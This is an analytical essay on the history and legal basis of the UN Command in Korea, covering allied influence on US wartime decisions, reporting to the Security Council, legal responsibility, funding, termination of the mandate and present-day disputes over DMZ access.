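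The allies had complained about MacArthur since at least December, but the official record does not show that they asked for his dismissal or that Truman acted for their sake. Truman's advisers cited American concerns. The Joint Chiefs said that a president must be able to rely on his commander, and that the public would think civilians had lost control of the military if MacArthur stayed. They distrusted MacArthur so much that they were hiding from him an order allowing the commander to strike air bases in Manchuria after a major air attack, because they feared he would use it too soon.

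The allies mattered indirectly in MacArthur's dismissal, because his statement wrecked a text that Washington had cleared with them. In his notice of dismissal, Truman said that MacArthur could not fully support the policies of the US government "and of the United Nations". Resolution 84 had left the choice of commander to the United States, so Truman could remove MacArthur in a day without the UN's consent. Under the same rule, the contributors could not remove him, although they feared him.

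### The Yalu power stations, June 1952

For most of the war, Washington spared the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu, which supplied power to China as well as North Korea. MacArthur forwarded a request to bomb them in February 1951, but the Joint Chiefs refused, citing his earlier statement that the plants were mostly inactive. Their intelligence committee later concluded that an attack would damage relations with other countries. From July 1951 the UN commander could attack North Korea's other hydroelectric plants at his discretion, but not the largest one on the Yalu, at Suiho.

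By June 1952 the armistice talks had stalled, and General Mark Clark, the new commander, wanted to increase the pressure. The U.S. State Department records that the Joint Chiefs told its officials about the plan on 18 June, five days before the attack, and asked whether they objected to including the Suiho plant on the Yalu. That left time to consult the allies as well. According to Korean War Online, American aircraft flew more than 1,300 bombing sorties in the days after the first raid. Suiho was badly damaged, ten other plants stopped working, and North Korea had almost no electricity for two weeks.

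The Labour Party and the press in Britain protested at once. The British defence minister, Lord Alexander, had just visited Clark, and nobody had told him about the plan. Acheson, who was in London that week, admitted to members of Parliament that Washington should have consulted them. A British general joined Clark's headquarters as a deputy chief of staff soon afterwards.

The British had no chance to influence the raids. Afterward they received an apology and a better view of the headquarters' work, which might give them earlier warning of future raids. Washington had little reason to regret the raids, since they had caused neither Chinese nor Soviet escalation. This episode is the strongest support for the view that consultation in Korea was a courtesy.

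### The Indian compromise on prisoners, late 1952

The talks had stalled over prisoners of war. Many of the Chinese and North Koreans in UNC camps did not want to go home, and the United States refused to force them. China and North Korea insisted that all prisoners return. In the autumn of 1952 the United States asked the General Assembly to endorse its position in a resolution with twenty-one sponsors.

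India's delegate, V. K. Krishna Menon, proposed instead that both sides hand their prisoners to a commission of neutral states. Under his plan, nobody could use force to make prisoners return or to stop them from returning. Acheson disliked the plan because it left unclear what would happen to those who still refused to go home, and he feared that indefinite detention would wear them down. Britain and Canada supported Menon and worked for changes that Washington could accept. The Soviet Union then denounced the plan, which made it easier for the Americans to vote for it. The Assembly adopted it on 3 December by 54 votes to 5.

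Washington gave up its preferred text because its closest allies were ready to vote for another, and a split between Western governments in the Assembly would have weakened the American position at the talks. The concession had little effect at first because China and North Korea rejected the plan. It became important in June 1953, when the two sides settled the prisoner question through a neutral commission with an Indian chairman.

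### South Korea and the armistice

South Korea supplied most of the troops but had less formal influence than any UN member in the coalition. It had no vote in the Assembly, and its army was under American command. Other contributors feared that Washington would widen the war, but President Syngman Rhee opposed an armistice because it would leave Korea divided and Chinese troops in the North.

Although Rhee could not persuade the Americans to keep fighting, he could make an armistice unworkable. On 18 June 1953, with the terms almost complete, his guards released about 27,000 North Korean prisoners who had refused to go home. This broke the agreement on prisoners that the UNC had just made. Washington then promised South Korea a defence treaty, economic aid and support for a larger army. In return, Rhee agreed not to obstruct the armistice, though South Korea never signed it.

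American officials still worried that Rhee would restart the war. *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea in the Absence of an Acceptable*, a policy paper by Lay from late 1953, set out a warning for him. If South Korea attacked by itself, UNC forces would not support it, the United States would supply nothing for the operation, and all American economic aid would end immediately. Washington was to give this warning both for itself and as "executive agent for the UN". Rhee could not fight for long without American supplies, but the United States also needed his army to hold the armistice line.

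### How historians judge the allies' influence

Stueck's later international history of the war treats the United Nations as a place where allied and neutral governments could combine to restrain the United States. Rosemary Foot gives more attention to disagreements inside Washington. In her account, officials seriously considered expanding the war, and the restraints on them included fear of Soviet intervention and a shortage of American forces as well as the allies' objections. Robert Barnes's *The US, the UN and the Korean War* (2014) argues that Commonwealth governments restrained Washington at the UN, but only when they were united and the danger of a wider war seemed greatest.

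Sceptics of allied influence can point to the decisions that mattered most on the battlefield. Washington decided to enter North Korea before the Assembly voted, bombed the Yalu bridges after a brief delay, and attacked the power stations without warning its main ally. Truman made Attlee a promise but refused to put it in writing. In several other cases, the allies asked for what American officials had already decided to do.

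The sceptical view cannot easily explain hot pursuit, the endorsement of the January ceasefire plan or the vote for Menon's proposal. In each case, American leaders gave up a clear preference, at least for a time, after other governments objected. But Foot's caution about causes is justified, because Washington also restrained itself when no ally was involved. In September 1950 the Joint Chiefs barred further raids on Rashin, a North Korean port seventeen miles from the Soviet border, after Acheson warned Truman of a violent Soviet reaction. In February 1951 they again refused to allow raids, though MacArthur called Rashin the last major strategic target in the North. The evidence best fits Barnes's view that the allies influenced American policy at certain moments, mainly over diplomacy, and had much less effect on military operations.

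### Where the leverage came from

The allies' troops gave them limited leverage. In October 1950, when victory seemed close, the Joint Chiefs approved a cut from 36,400 to about 16,760 in the ground troops planned from countries other than the United States and South Korea. MacArthur told Truman that units still on their way were "useless from the military point of view" but gave the operation a "United Nations flavor". Washington dropped most of the cuts after China intervened. Even then, the threat to withdraw a battalion was mainly political, since a withdrawal would have shown that the coalition was breaking up.

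Votes mattered more after the Soviet Union returned to the Security Council, because the United States then needed the General Assembly to condemn China, recommend an embargo and support its terms for an armistice. It did not need a vote to send aircraft over North Korea, which helps explain why the allies changed resolutions more often than military orders.

Alliances in Europe gave Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands further influence over Washington, independent of Korea. In January 1951, Truman wrote to MacArthur that the UN majority included the nations "whom we would desperately need to count on as allies" if the Soviet Union attacked. India had no such alliance to offer and only one vote, but it could talk to Beijing and sometimes persuade other Asian and Arab governments to support its position.

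The allies' arguments were persuasive because American leaders shared their fear of a wider war. This fear was strong in November 1950 and the following January, but weaker in the confident weeks after Inchon and by the summer of 1952, when the front had been stable for a year. To influence a decision, the allies also had to know about it in time and agree among themselves. They met neither condition over the power stations, and in October 1950 most of them wanted the advance.

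None of this leverage came from Resolution 84. Large allies could use their other ties to Washington, while a small contributor with only a battalion to withdraw had little to bargain with. A drafter who wants every contributor to have a say should therefore list the decisions that require prior consultation, such as entering new territory, attacking a new class of target or using a new kind of weapon. The commanding state will want an exception for emergencies. MacArthur's message about the Yalu bridges shows how easily a commander can claim one, so the text should also require the commanding state to explain afterwards why it could not wait.

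## Reporting, responsibility and cost

In Resolution 84, the Security Council asked the United States, as the commanding state, to report to it "as appropriate". The Council did not settle who would be responsible for harm the force caused or who would pay for the war.

### From MacArthur's headquarters to the Council

In late July 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told MacArthur to report to them every two weeks. They passed each report to the Secretary of Defense, who sent it to the State Department, and the American delegation then presented it to the Council. According to Korean War Online, the Joint Chiefs promised to consult MacArthur before altering his text if political considerations obliged them to do so. The Council had no such protection, since it received only the final version and could not tell how much Washington had changed, though it may have been very little.

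Council members discussed the first report on 28 July, three days after it arrived. Their remarks in the UN Security Council's *478th Meeting* (1950) were mostly praise. The French delegate admired the Americans' speed and spirit of sacrifice, and Jebb commended the commanders and their staffs. Tsiang, the Chinese Nationalist delegate, said he was not competent to discuss the technical side of the war, and used the report to argue that the "iron curtain" was incompatible with world peace. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council to the General Assembly* (1951) adds that India raised the question of rebuilding Korea, but it records no decision on the American report.

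One report did lead to decisions. In early November the command sent a special report on the Chinese troops it was encountering in Korea. The Council invited Beijing to send a representative to discuss it, and six members proposed a resolution calling on all states to stop helping the North Koreans. The Soviet Union vetoed that draft on 30 November, and the Chinese representative, who had come to New York, refused to discuss Korea under the Council's wording of the item. The special report described a new situation that called for a response, whereas the regular reports mostly recounted past fighting.

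The Council received plenty of documents. On 24 October 1950 the American delegation forwarded three communiqués that MacArthur had issued in the previous 24 hours, one of them numbered 581, "for the information of the Security Council" (the UN Security Council's *Note dated 24 October 1950 from the representative of the United States* (1950)).

On 31 January 1951 the Council voted unanimously to remove Korea from the list of matters it was dealing with. Britain proposed this because Article 12 of the Charter bars the General Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute while the Council is handling it, and the Assembly was about to condemn China. The Soviet delegate voted in favour because, in his view, the Council had taken up the subject illegally. Britain maintained that the earlier resolutions stayed in force and that the Council could return to Korea at any time. The United States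 was still reporting to the Council, which no longer had the war on its agenda.

In April 1951 American officials drafted a report for Truman to send under paragraph 6 of Resolution 84. The State Department text would have announced that the United States, as the unified command, was ready to arrange an end to the fighting, followed by a phased withdrawal of non-Korean forces. It would also have warned that the command would protect its troops from major attack "from other quarters", which hinted at action outside Korea. Truman never sent the report, which would have given other governments a chance to respond to both points.

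### How often the reports came

By 24 July 1953, three days before the armistice, the United States had reached its sixty-sixth report, according to the UN Security Council's *Supplement for July, August and September 1953* (1953). The reports averaged about one every seventeen days, close to the interval the Joint Chiefs had ordered. A special report on the armistice followed in August.

By the late 1960s the United Nations Command issued few reports. Its *Report of UNC* (1968), dated 3 October, was only the third in eleven months, and all three dealt with North Korean infiltration of the South. The command later moved to something like an annual survey. In December 1976 the American ambassador forwarded one that covered almost sixteen months (Scranton's *Report on the Activities of the United Nations Command (UNC)* (1976)). The next survey covered a period starting the day after that one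 ended, and the following survey, a year later, also continued without a gap.

The date of the last report is uncertain. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 19 December 2010 from the Permanent Representative* (2010) introduced the special report on Yeonpyeong Island. According to Asia Times, the UNC's deputy commander still spoke of an annual report in 2019.

In its survey for 1996, the command reported that it had sent observers to its guard posts in or along the Demilitarized Zone 92 times, investigated eight alleged violations and met North Korean officers 44 times at Panmunjom. It also reported that North Korea had refused to join investigations of more than 170 serious incidents since 1967, and it urged "the international community" to oppose North Korea's attempts to dismantle the armistice machinery. This information was useful, but it reached the Council seven months after the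 year had ended, and the American ambassador's covering letter asked only that the UN circulate it as a Council document (Richardson (1997), in *Letter dated 28 July 1997 from the Permanent Representative*). Such a letter is a good sign that reporting has failed as a form of control, because the members have nothing to approve, refuse or amend.

In its reports, the command also made legal claims on which the Council never voted. In the survey for 1996, it asserted that the Council had authorized it to negotiate an armistice, although Resolution 84 does not mention one. It also changed its account of the reporting clause. In the survey for 1977, it correctly wrote that the Council had "requested the United States" to provide reports. By the survey for 1994, the United Nations Command (1995) wrote that the Council had "directed the unified command" to do so. The later wording wrongly implies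 that the Council gives the command orders.

The Joint Chiefs' instruction of May 2026 loosens the duty further by providing that the US government "may, as appropriate" pass the command's reports to the United Nations. Resolution 84 had left only the timing and content of the reports to Washington, but the word "may" makes sending them optional. The US government could send nothing for ten years and still comply with the instruction, though that would hardly be in the spirit of Resolution 84.

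A more useful reporting clause would require the mandating body to debate each report within a fixed number of days. It would also require the commanding state to list in each report any harm to third parties and any decision it expects to take before the next report. A longer clause would not by itself have helped much, since the Council already had more communiqués than it could use.

### Attacks on a Chinese and a Soviet airfield

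On 28 August 1950 China complained to the UN that American aircraft had crossed the Yalu the day before, fired on railway stations and carriages, and killed or wounded people. The United States answered that its pilots had strict orders to stay out of China and that it had no evidence of a violation. Two days later its delegate conceded that one aircraft might have attacked a Chinese airstrip by mistake.

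The American delegate proposed a commission of two, one member named by India and one by Sweden, to investigate on the spot with access to the command's records. The United States would pay the Secretary-General whatever damages the commission thought fair, and he would pass the money to the injured parties.

Delegates also disagreed about whose aircraft these were. The original title of the agenda item named the "United States air forces", and the American delegate wanted to change this to "United Nations aircraft". The Council settled on "Complaint of bombing by air forces of the territory of China", which did not attribute the bombing to anyone.

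On 11 September six members voted to let a representative from Beijing attend, one vote too few. The next day seven members voted for the commission, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Soviet delegate argued that the United States had already admitted the violation and wanted the commission in order to bury the question and spy on China. The American offer of payment depended on an impartial investigation, which the veto prevented.

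The command investigated itself instead. On 2 October the United States informed the Council that two aircraft "supplied by the United States to the United Nations Command" had fired on an airstrip near Antung on 27 August. It said it had found nothing to support China's other charges from August. It had already admitted that another of its aircraft might have dropped bombs near Antung on 22 September.

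Six days after that letter, two American jets attacked an airfield at Sukhaya Rechka, in the Soviet Far East. The senior American diplomat in Moscow suspected that the Soviet government was collecting such incidents for propaganda, and urged Washington to finish its inquiry and publish the result (Barbour (1950), in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*). On 19 October the United States apologized. According to the UN Security Council's *Note dated 19 October 1950 from the representative of the United States* (1950), the pilots had made a navigation error and attacked without identifying their target. The air force had relieved the commander of their group and begun disciplinary measures against both pilots. The United States offered to pay for any damage that a UN commission, "or any other appropriate procedure", found.

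In both cases the American government admitted fault and offered to pay. The UN would have assessed the damage and, in the Chinese case, handed over the payment. This was a sensible division of work, but it failed over China because the Council had to create the commission after the event, and the Soviet Union vetoed it in September. Setting up a small commission for claims under Resolution 84 in July would have avoided that veto.

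Korean civilians had far less means than China and the Soviet Union to make Washington answer. North Korea sent the Council several cables in 1951 alleging atrocities, but by then the Council had removed Korea from its list of matters under consideration and did no more than receive them. In the South, American soldiers killed refugees at No Gun Ri in July 1950. The US Army investigated fully only after journalists published survivors' accounts in 1999. President Bill Clinton expressed regret in 2001 but did not offer the families individual compensation, and the UN had no procedure through which the families could have claimed it.

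### Three legal tests applied to the command

Courts and legal experts later developed tests for deciding whether the conduct of troops in such operations counts legally as the UN's or a state's. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, included one in its articles on the responsibility of international organizations, completed in 2011. Under Article 7, when a state places troops at an organization's disposal, their conduct counts as the organization's if the organization has "effective control" over that conduct. According to the Commission's commentary, this depends on who in fact controlled the particular act, not just on who held overall command.

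The attack on Sukhaya Rechka is an easy case under this test. American officers gave the pilots their orders and punished them for disobeying, and no UN official had any role in the mission. Article 7 may not even apply, because Resolution 84 asked states to make forces available to a command under the United States, not to the UN. The UN takes the same general view. Boutros-Ghali wrote in a 1996 report that states conducting an authorized operation under national command are responsible for what the force does.

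Under the 2011 articles, an organization can also be liable if it evades its own obligations by authorizing its members to do something it could not lawfully do itself. A 2009 draft of that rule had covered recommendations too, but the Commission dropped them from the final version. Because Resolution 84 uses the verb "recommends", the UN would avoid liability under this rule too.

The European Court of Human Rights used a test more favourable to states in *Behrami and Saramati* (2007). In 2000, boys in Kosovo found unexploded bomblets from NATO's air campaign. One boy died and his brother lost his sight. Their father brought a case against France, whose troops led the international force in that sector. Another man, Ruzhdi Saramati, complained that the force had detained him unlawfully. The Court refused to hear either case. Its test was whether the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority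 and control" and delegated only operational command. It decided that the Council had, because the Council had authorized the force explicitly and in advance, defined its task with reasonable precision, required reports and kept the subject on its agenda.

The UNC fits that description badly. American forces were already fighting when the Council passed Resolution 84, the objective was broad enough to cover an invasion of the North, and the Council let the United States decide when to report. A court that read *Behrami* broadly might still attribute some acts of autumn 1950 to the UN, since the Council was then debating the war and receiving special reports on it. That argument is much weaker after 31 January 1951, when the Council removed Korea from the list of matters before it.

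Many lawyers criticized *Behrami* because it let states avoid claims by attributing conduct to the UN, which is immune from suit in most courts. In *Al-Jedda* (2011) the same Court reached a different result. British troops in Iraq had held Hilal al-Jedda for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that the detention was the UN's act because the Council had authorized the multinational force. The Court found that the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority and control over the troops. The United States and Britain had set up their unified command before the Council authorized the force, and the authorization did not change it. The American duty to report to the Council did not make the detention a UN act either.

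That reasoning applies to Korea almost unchanged. The United States had a command in the field before 7 July 1950, kept it afterwards and sent reports to the Security Council. All three tests therefore point to states rather than the UN as responsible, though *Behrami* leaves some doubt about the first months. The rulings are only a guide, because neither the United States nor South Korea is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

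If the UN is not responsible, a victim must still identify the state that is. The Commission's earlier articles, on the responsibility of states, attribute a borrowed unit's conduct to the borrowing state only if the unit acts under that state's exclusive direction. Contributing states in Korea disciplined their own soldiers and could recall them, so they would usually remain responsible, perhaps together with the United States. Consistent with this, Norton concludes that every government that sent forces was a belligerent in the war and is technically a party to the armistice.

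The present arrangement in the Demilitarized Zone divides responsibility similarly. South Korean soldiers police the southern half, while the UNC's American commander is "ultimately responsible" for his side's compliance with the armistice, according to the report that Richardson forwarded. If a guard wrongly shot someone there, South Korea would probably be held responsible first, and the United States too if a UNC officer had given the order. A mandate can spare victims from having to work out which state is responsible by naming one state that must receive and pay claims and letting it recover the money from its partners.

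### Who paid for the war

Resolution 84 has no clause on funding the war. The UN could not have paid for it anyway, since its regular budget was only about $50 million a year. The US Congressional Research Service later put the American cost at about $30 billion in the prices of the time. Contributing states were supposed to pay for their own forces, and governments gave money voluntarily to a separate UN agency for rebuilding Korea.

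Many contributors could not supply a unit so far from home. The United States provided food, fuel, ammunition, transport and often weapons, and expected repayment in dollars, though it was usually willing to settle the account later. Some governments signed formal agreements, including South Africa, which in June 1952 promised to repay the United States for supplies and services and accepted that its forces would carry out the commander's orders before raising any objection.

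Under an agreement of July 1950, South Korea, the poorest state in the coalition, lent the UNC local currency for its expenses in Korea. The loans added to severe inflation, and South Korea and the United States argued for years about how much the United States owed and at what exchange rate.

Dependence on American supply limited what a contributor's officers could decide in the field. Jebb had told the Council on 28 July 1950 that Britain would send a "self-contained" ground force with its own tanks, artillery and engineers. Before that force was ready, Britain sent two infantry battalions from Hong Kong with no artillery and little transport. On 23 September one of them, the Argylls, was holding a hill when it lost American artillery support. The battalion called for an air strike, and American aircraft hit the British position by mistake, causing about sixty casualties. A unit with its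 own artillery might have needed the aircraft less.

However, governments did not gain much more say over the war by supplying their own troops. By 1952 Britain and its Commonwealth partners had a division in Korea with mostly British equipment, yet the British government had no warning of the raids on the Yalu power stations. In the Gulf War, other governments covered most of the American costs, but they did not get a share of command either. Contributors who want something in return for their money have to write it into the agreement and pay in instalments, so that they still have money to withhold.

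## Ending the mandate, and the powers held until then

The Security Council set no end date in Resolution 84, so the United Nations Command (UNC) continues until someone ends it. *Legal Aspects of the UN Presence in Korea*, a 1972 State Department paper, describes two ways to do so. The Council could repeal the resolution, or only paragraph 3, which recommended the unified command. The United States could also end the UNC unilaterally by reporting to the Council that it would no longer serve as the unified command.

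It would be much easier for the United States to resign the mandate than for the Security Council to repeal it. A repeal would need nine votes in today's Council, and the United States, Britain and France, which all belong to the UNC, could each veto it. The United States could resign without anyone else's vote. Vice-Admiral Stuart Mayer, an Australian who was then the UNC's deputy commander, told Asia Times in 2021 that "the mandate goes away" once there is peace and security in the area. In his view, the time to recommend closing the command would come when the United States, which holds the mandate, was satisfied that the mission was done.

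### The reverse veto and its remedies

In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the legal scholar David Caron called this problem the "reverse veto", a permanent member's power to block the Council from ending a measure it has already adopted. An action can therefore continue after the major powers stop agreeing on it, even though the ordinary veto stops the Council from starting one without their agreement. Resolution 84 needed seven votes to pass, but a single permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing any attempt to end it.

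As a remedy, Caron proposed a clause in the original resolution that would let the Council end the measure later by an agreed majority, with no veto. The permanent members would accept the clause at the start, when each could still block the whole resolution. One objection is that the Charter gives permanent members a veto over all decisions of substance, and a resolution cannot amend the Charter. The best answer is that the later vote would only fulfil a condition of the first decision, which every permanent member had agreed to.

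Galbraith (2021) describes a related device, the "trigger termination", which lets an actor other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The Council used one in Resolution 2231, which helped implement the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any one of the seven nations that negotiated the deal could end key provisions on thirty days' notice if it believed that another was not substantially complying. Those provisions had lifted UN sanctions on Iran, so ending them would restore the sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China denied that the notice was valid, so governments can still dispute whether the holder of a trigger had the right to use it.

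A sunset clause, the most common remedy, requires a mandate's supporters to win a new vote to keep it. That would have been risky in Korea, because a one-year mandate would have expired in July 1951, in the middle of the war, when the Soviet delegate was back in the Council and could veto a renewal. Caron's clause would have worked better, because the mandate would have continued until a majority wanted to end it. Letting South Korea trigger termination would also have made sense, since the war was on its territory. The United States would have wanted long notice and no termination during a battle, and both conditions are easy to draft.

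### The offer of 1975

The command came closest to ending in 1975. By then the General Assembly had many members that had joined since the decisions of 1950. In November 1973 the Assembly agreed by consensus to dissolve its commission for the unification of Korea. In December 1974, in the resolution *Question of Korea*, it expressed the hope that the Security Council would consider dissolving the UNC as well, "in conjunction with appropriate arrangements to maintain the Armistice Agreement".

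The United States could agree without withdrawing its forces because, according to the State Department paper, they were in South Korea under a defence treaty between the two countries and did not need a UN resolution to stay. The other states' contribution to the UN coalition had shrunk to a token. In May 1971 they had 201 people in Korea, 168 of them Thai.

The armistice made it difficult to end the command, because the UNC's commander had signed it for the southern side. The lawyers warned that if his post disappeared, China and North Korea could argue "with some justification" that nobody on that side was clearly bound by the armistice. The commander also appointed five of the ten members of the Military Armistice Commission, the joint body that supervised the ceasefire, and the agreement made no provision for abolishing his post. The UNC still had operational control of South Korea's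 army too, which gave the North some assurance that the South would respect the truce. The lawyers advised against ending the command without an overall settlement.

President Richard Nixon approved a plan in March 1974 to negotiate a replacement for the UNC. On 27 June 1975 the United States told the Council's president that it would dissolve the command on 1 January 1976 if China and North Korea first agreed to keep the armistice in force, with American and South Korean officers taking over the commander's duties.

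North Korea wanted a peace agreement with the United States and the departure of American troops. Its supporters put forward their own draft in the Assembly, which adopted both texts on 18 November 1975:

| | Resolution 3390 A | Resolution 3390 B |
|---|---|---|
| Main supporters | The United States, Japan and their allies | China, the Soviet Union, Algeria and other supporters of North Korea |
| The UNC | Dissolve it by 1 January 1976, with arrangements to keep the armistice | Dissolve it |
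| The armistice | Maintain it by other means | Replace it with a peace agreement between the "real parties" |
| Foreign troops | None under the UN flag after dissolution | Withdraw all those under the UN flag |
| For, against, abstained | 59, 51, 29 | 54, 43, 42 |

The UN General Assembly's *Question of Korea* (1975) records only 43 votes against the second text, 3390 B, so at least sixteen of the 59 states that had supported 3390 A did not vote against its rival. This helps to explain how the assembly could adopt both resolutions in one day. Many governments evidently wanted the command to end and did not much mind whose conditions applied.

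Neither resolution had any effect, because the Assembly could only make recommendations and each side rejected the other's terms. North Korea used "real parties" to mean itself and the United States, which left out South Korea. The United States would not dissolve the UNC without a promise to keep the armistice in force, and the date it had offered for dissolution passed. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom in a dispute over trimming a tree. That autumn both sides withdrew their new draft resolutions on Korea, and the Assembly has not adopted another resolution on dissolving the command.

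The American condition was reasonable, because without it the ceasefire would have rested on an agreement with no clear signatory on one side. But it also meant that North Korea, by refusing to agree, helped to preserve the command it wanted to abolish. President Jimmy Carter later tried to scrap the UNC, according to the security analyst Euan Graham, but it remained in place. The creation of the Combined Forces Command in 1978 removed one of the lawyers' objections, since operational control of South Korea's army no longer depended on the UNC, although the armistice and a set of agreements with Japan still did.

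### Powers from the armistice

General Mark Clark signed the Armistice Agreement on 27 July 1953 as the UNC's commander-in-chief, opposite the North Korean and Chinese commanders. His signature gave the post duties that were not in Resolution 84. Under paragraph 17, the signatories "and their successors in command" are responsible for complying with the agreement and enforcing it. Paragraph 9 bars everyone, "military or civilian", from the Demilitarized Zone, except people engaged in civil administration and relief and those authorized by the Military Armistice Commission. Paragraph 10 makes the UNC commander responsible for civil administration in the southern half of the zone, up to the Military Demarcation Line.

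The Military Armistice Commission no longer works as a joint body, because North Korea and China withdrew from it in 1994. Since then the UNC has in practice decided alone who may enter the Demilitarized Zone from the south.

The armistice has no end date either. Paragraph 62, which Norton quotes, keeps it in effect "until expressly superseded" by an agreement for a peaceful settlement. The governments met in Geneva from April to June 1954 to seek a settlement but failed to reach one. Until there is a settlement, the opposing commanders can amend the text only by mutual agreement. Norton proposed replacing the armistice with an agreement among the two Koreas, the United States and China, which the Security Council would then endorse.

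The mandate and the armistice could therefore end separately. If the Council repealed Resolution 84, the armistice would remain, with some doubt about who was responsible for it in the South. If the governments made peace, the UNC would lose its powers in the DMZ even though Resolution 84 had not been repealed.

| What the UNC does | Legal source | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands forces that contributing states place under it | Resolution 84, paragraph 3 | The Council, the United States, or each contributor for its own forces |
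| Flies the UN flag | Resolution 84, paragraph 5 | The Council or the United States |
| Controls entry to the southern half of the DMZ and investigates violations there | The Armistice Agreement | The opposing commanders by amendment, or the governments by a peace settlement |
| Uses bases in Japan | A 1954 agreement with Japan | The agreement lapses when UN forces have left Japan |

### The bases in Japan

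Under the 1954 agreement, contributing states could keep forces in Japan to support the operation in Korea. The State Department's lawyers found the agreement surprisingly fragile. UN forces had to leave Japan within ninety days of leaving Korea, and the agreement would end once they had all left Japan. American troops did not count, because the United States had signed as the unified command and not as a state sending forces. Other countries' liaison officers, whom Washington had consistently refused to call "forces", did not count either. By 1972 the agreement depended on one small Thai air force unit in Japan.

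A secret minute of June 1960 gave the United States another reason to value the UNC. Washington had promised to consult the Japanese government before using bases in Japan for combat. In the minute, Japan allowed an exception for emergencies. If an attack that violated the armistice struck "the United Nations forces in Korea", American forces in Japan could respond at once under the unified command. In 1972 nearly all those "United Nations forces" were South Koreans under the UNC's operational control. If the command ended, only the 168 Thais in Korea could still be called United Nations forces, and the lawyers thought it would be "disingenuous in the extreme" to use an attack on them as grounds for skipping consultation. A Japanese government panel confirmed the minute's existence in 2010.

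The agreement with Japan remained in force. When Graham wrote about the UNC in 2017, an Australian officer was running its rear headquarters at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo. Eight states took part: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, New Zealand, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey. If the UNC closed, these states would have to negotiate new terms with Japan. Arrangements like this accumulate during a long mandate, and each gives some government another reason to keep the mandate.

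### New members for an old mandate

By 2017 the American commander, General Vincent Brooks, wanted to "revitalise" the UNC. Graham reports that this meant giving it its own staff, instead of officers who also had jobs elsewhere, and closer contact with the contributing states. The timing reflected alarm over North Korea's nuclear weapons, and Graham thought planners saw the UNC as a template for building a coalition. In 2018 a Canadian became the first deputy commander from outside the United States. Mayer, who succeeded him, told Asia Times that for American generals in charge of three commands, "the job they thought of last was the UNC job".

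Germany's accession in August 2024 extended the UNC's revival. West Germany had sent no troops to the war. It ran a Red Cross hospital in Busan from 1954, after the armistice, and joined the United Nations only in 1973. In 2019 South Korea's government objected to a German plan to post a liaison officer to the UNC, but a different government welcomed Germany as a full member five years later.

The Council did not vote on Germany's accession in 2024, and the open-ended text it had adopted in 1950 did not require a vote. The United States could therefore enlarge the coalition without a new resolution, which would have faced Russian and Chinese vetoes.

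Enlarging the command commits its members to little. Of the members, only the United States has a legal duty to defend South Korea, although a person from another member state told Asia Times that there was a moral one. Mayer denied that the command was trying to become "an Asian NATO". That assurance is hard to enforce because the Council has no regular occasion to ask about it.

### Who may enter the DMZ

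South Korea's quarrel with the UNC is mainly about the armistice powers. It became public in 2018, when the UNC halted the railway inspection that Russia raised in the Security Council. The UNC said the train lacked the paperwork for a sanctions check, and let it through once the South Koreans filed the documents. The plan to connect the two railways stalled after the American and North Korean leaders failed to reach a deal in Hanoi in 2019, so the delay probably changed little. But it showed South Koreans that an American general could stop their government's train on their own side of the border. Moon Chung-in, who has advised three South Korean presidents, described the UNC to Asia Times as "an organization above our chief of staff".

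In late 2025 lawmakers from the ruling Democratic Party proposed a bill giving the government more freedom to approve non-military visits to the DMZ. Chung Dong-young, the minister for relations with North Korea, supported it. The UNC replied with a rare public statement claiming "exclusive authority" over access (Bahk, 2026, *UNC, S. Korean gov't clash over NK's border activity*).

By then the UNC had shut out the government's own researchers for more than a year. In *'韓은 남쪽철책부터' 유엔사 거부로 정부 DMZ조사 2년5개월째 중단*, a report for the Yonhap news agency, 하 (2026) writes that from 2020 four government bodies surveyed the zone's wildlife, its forests, the sites of its vanished villages and its case for UNESCO World Heritage status. They worked between May and October each year, including during the Covid-19 pandemic. In May 2024 the UNC refused them entry, citing the "security situation", while activists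 in the South were sending leaflets across the border and the North was replying with balloons full of rubbish.

The UNC has refused every such request since. The climate ministry asked again in May 2026 and waited two months for an answer. This time the UNC gave a different reason, that a 2018 military agreement between the two Koreas had lapsed. It also closed the stretches of three public walking routes that pass through the zone. When Yonhap asked about the surveys, the UNC said it had to weigh the possible value of the research against the risk to people entering the DMZ.

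The dispute has spread to a history hall on the Gyeongui railway line that the South Korean government had run for 23 years. The UNC has demanded a change in who has jurisdiction over it, according to *정부 현장조사까지 막은 유엔사…DMZ 관할권 갈등, 주권 논란으로 확산* (2026), a report in the Seoul daily 서울신문.

### Sovereignty and the armistice

Seoul argues that it should decide on peaceful uses of the southern half of the DMZ, which is South Korean territory, and that the UNC should confine itself to soldiers and weapons. South Korean citizens live there, in the village of Daeseong-dong. In the preamble to the armistice, the commanders described its terms as "purely military in character", and counting birds or looking for the remains of villages is not military activity. South Korea also never signed the armistice. It accepted foreign command in a war for survival, and it is now a rich democracy with a large army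 of its own. Four seasons of surveys before the ban did not endanger the truce, which suggests that such surveys are compatible with it.

The UNC bases its claim to control entry on its responsibility for what happens in the zone. A commander who must answer for violations needs to know who is there, and a civilian who steps on a mine or strays across the line can start a crisis as easily as a soldier can. The drafters of the armistice evidently agreed, since they applied the entry rule to civilians. If South Korea's parliament could let a ministry decide who enters, North Korea could claim that the South had rewritten an agreement that only the opposing commanders can amend.

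Outside control can also restrain the South. Chun In-bum, a retired South Korean general, told Asia Times that the UNC investigated every shooting in the DMZ and often found that South Korean troops had overreacted. In 2015, after a North Korean mine critically wounded two soldiers, the South's forces wanted to bring heavy weapons into the zone. The armistice forbids this, and the UNC refused.

The UNC has the better argument about who decides on entry, because a general description in the preamble cannot cancel a rule that names civilians. Seoul has a stronger case when it objects to how the UNC has used the power. The armistice allows the commander to admit researchers, as he did for four years, and does not make entry depend on the 2018 agreement. A blanket refusal lasting more than two years looks more like a policy than a judgement about the risk of each visit. South Korea has nowhere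 to appeal, because the joint commission has collapsed and the commander's superiors are in Washington.

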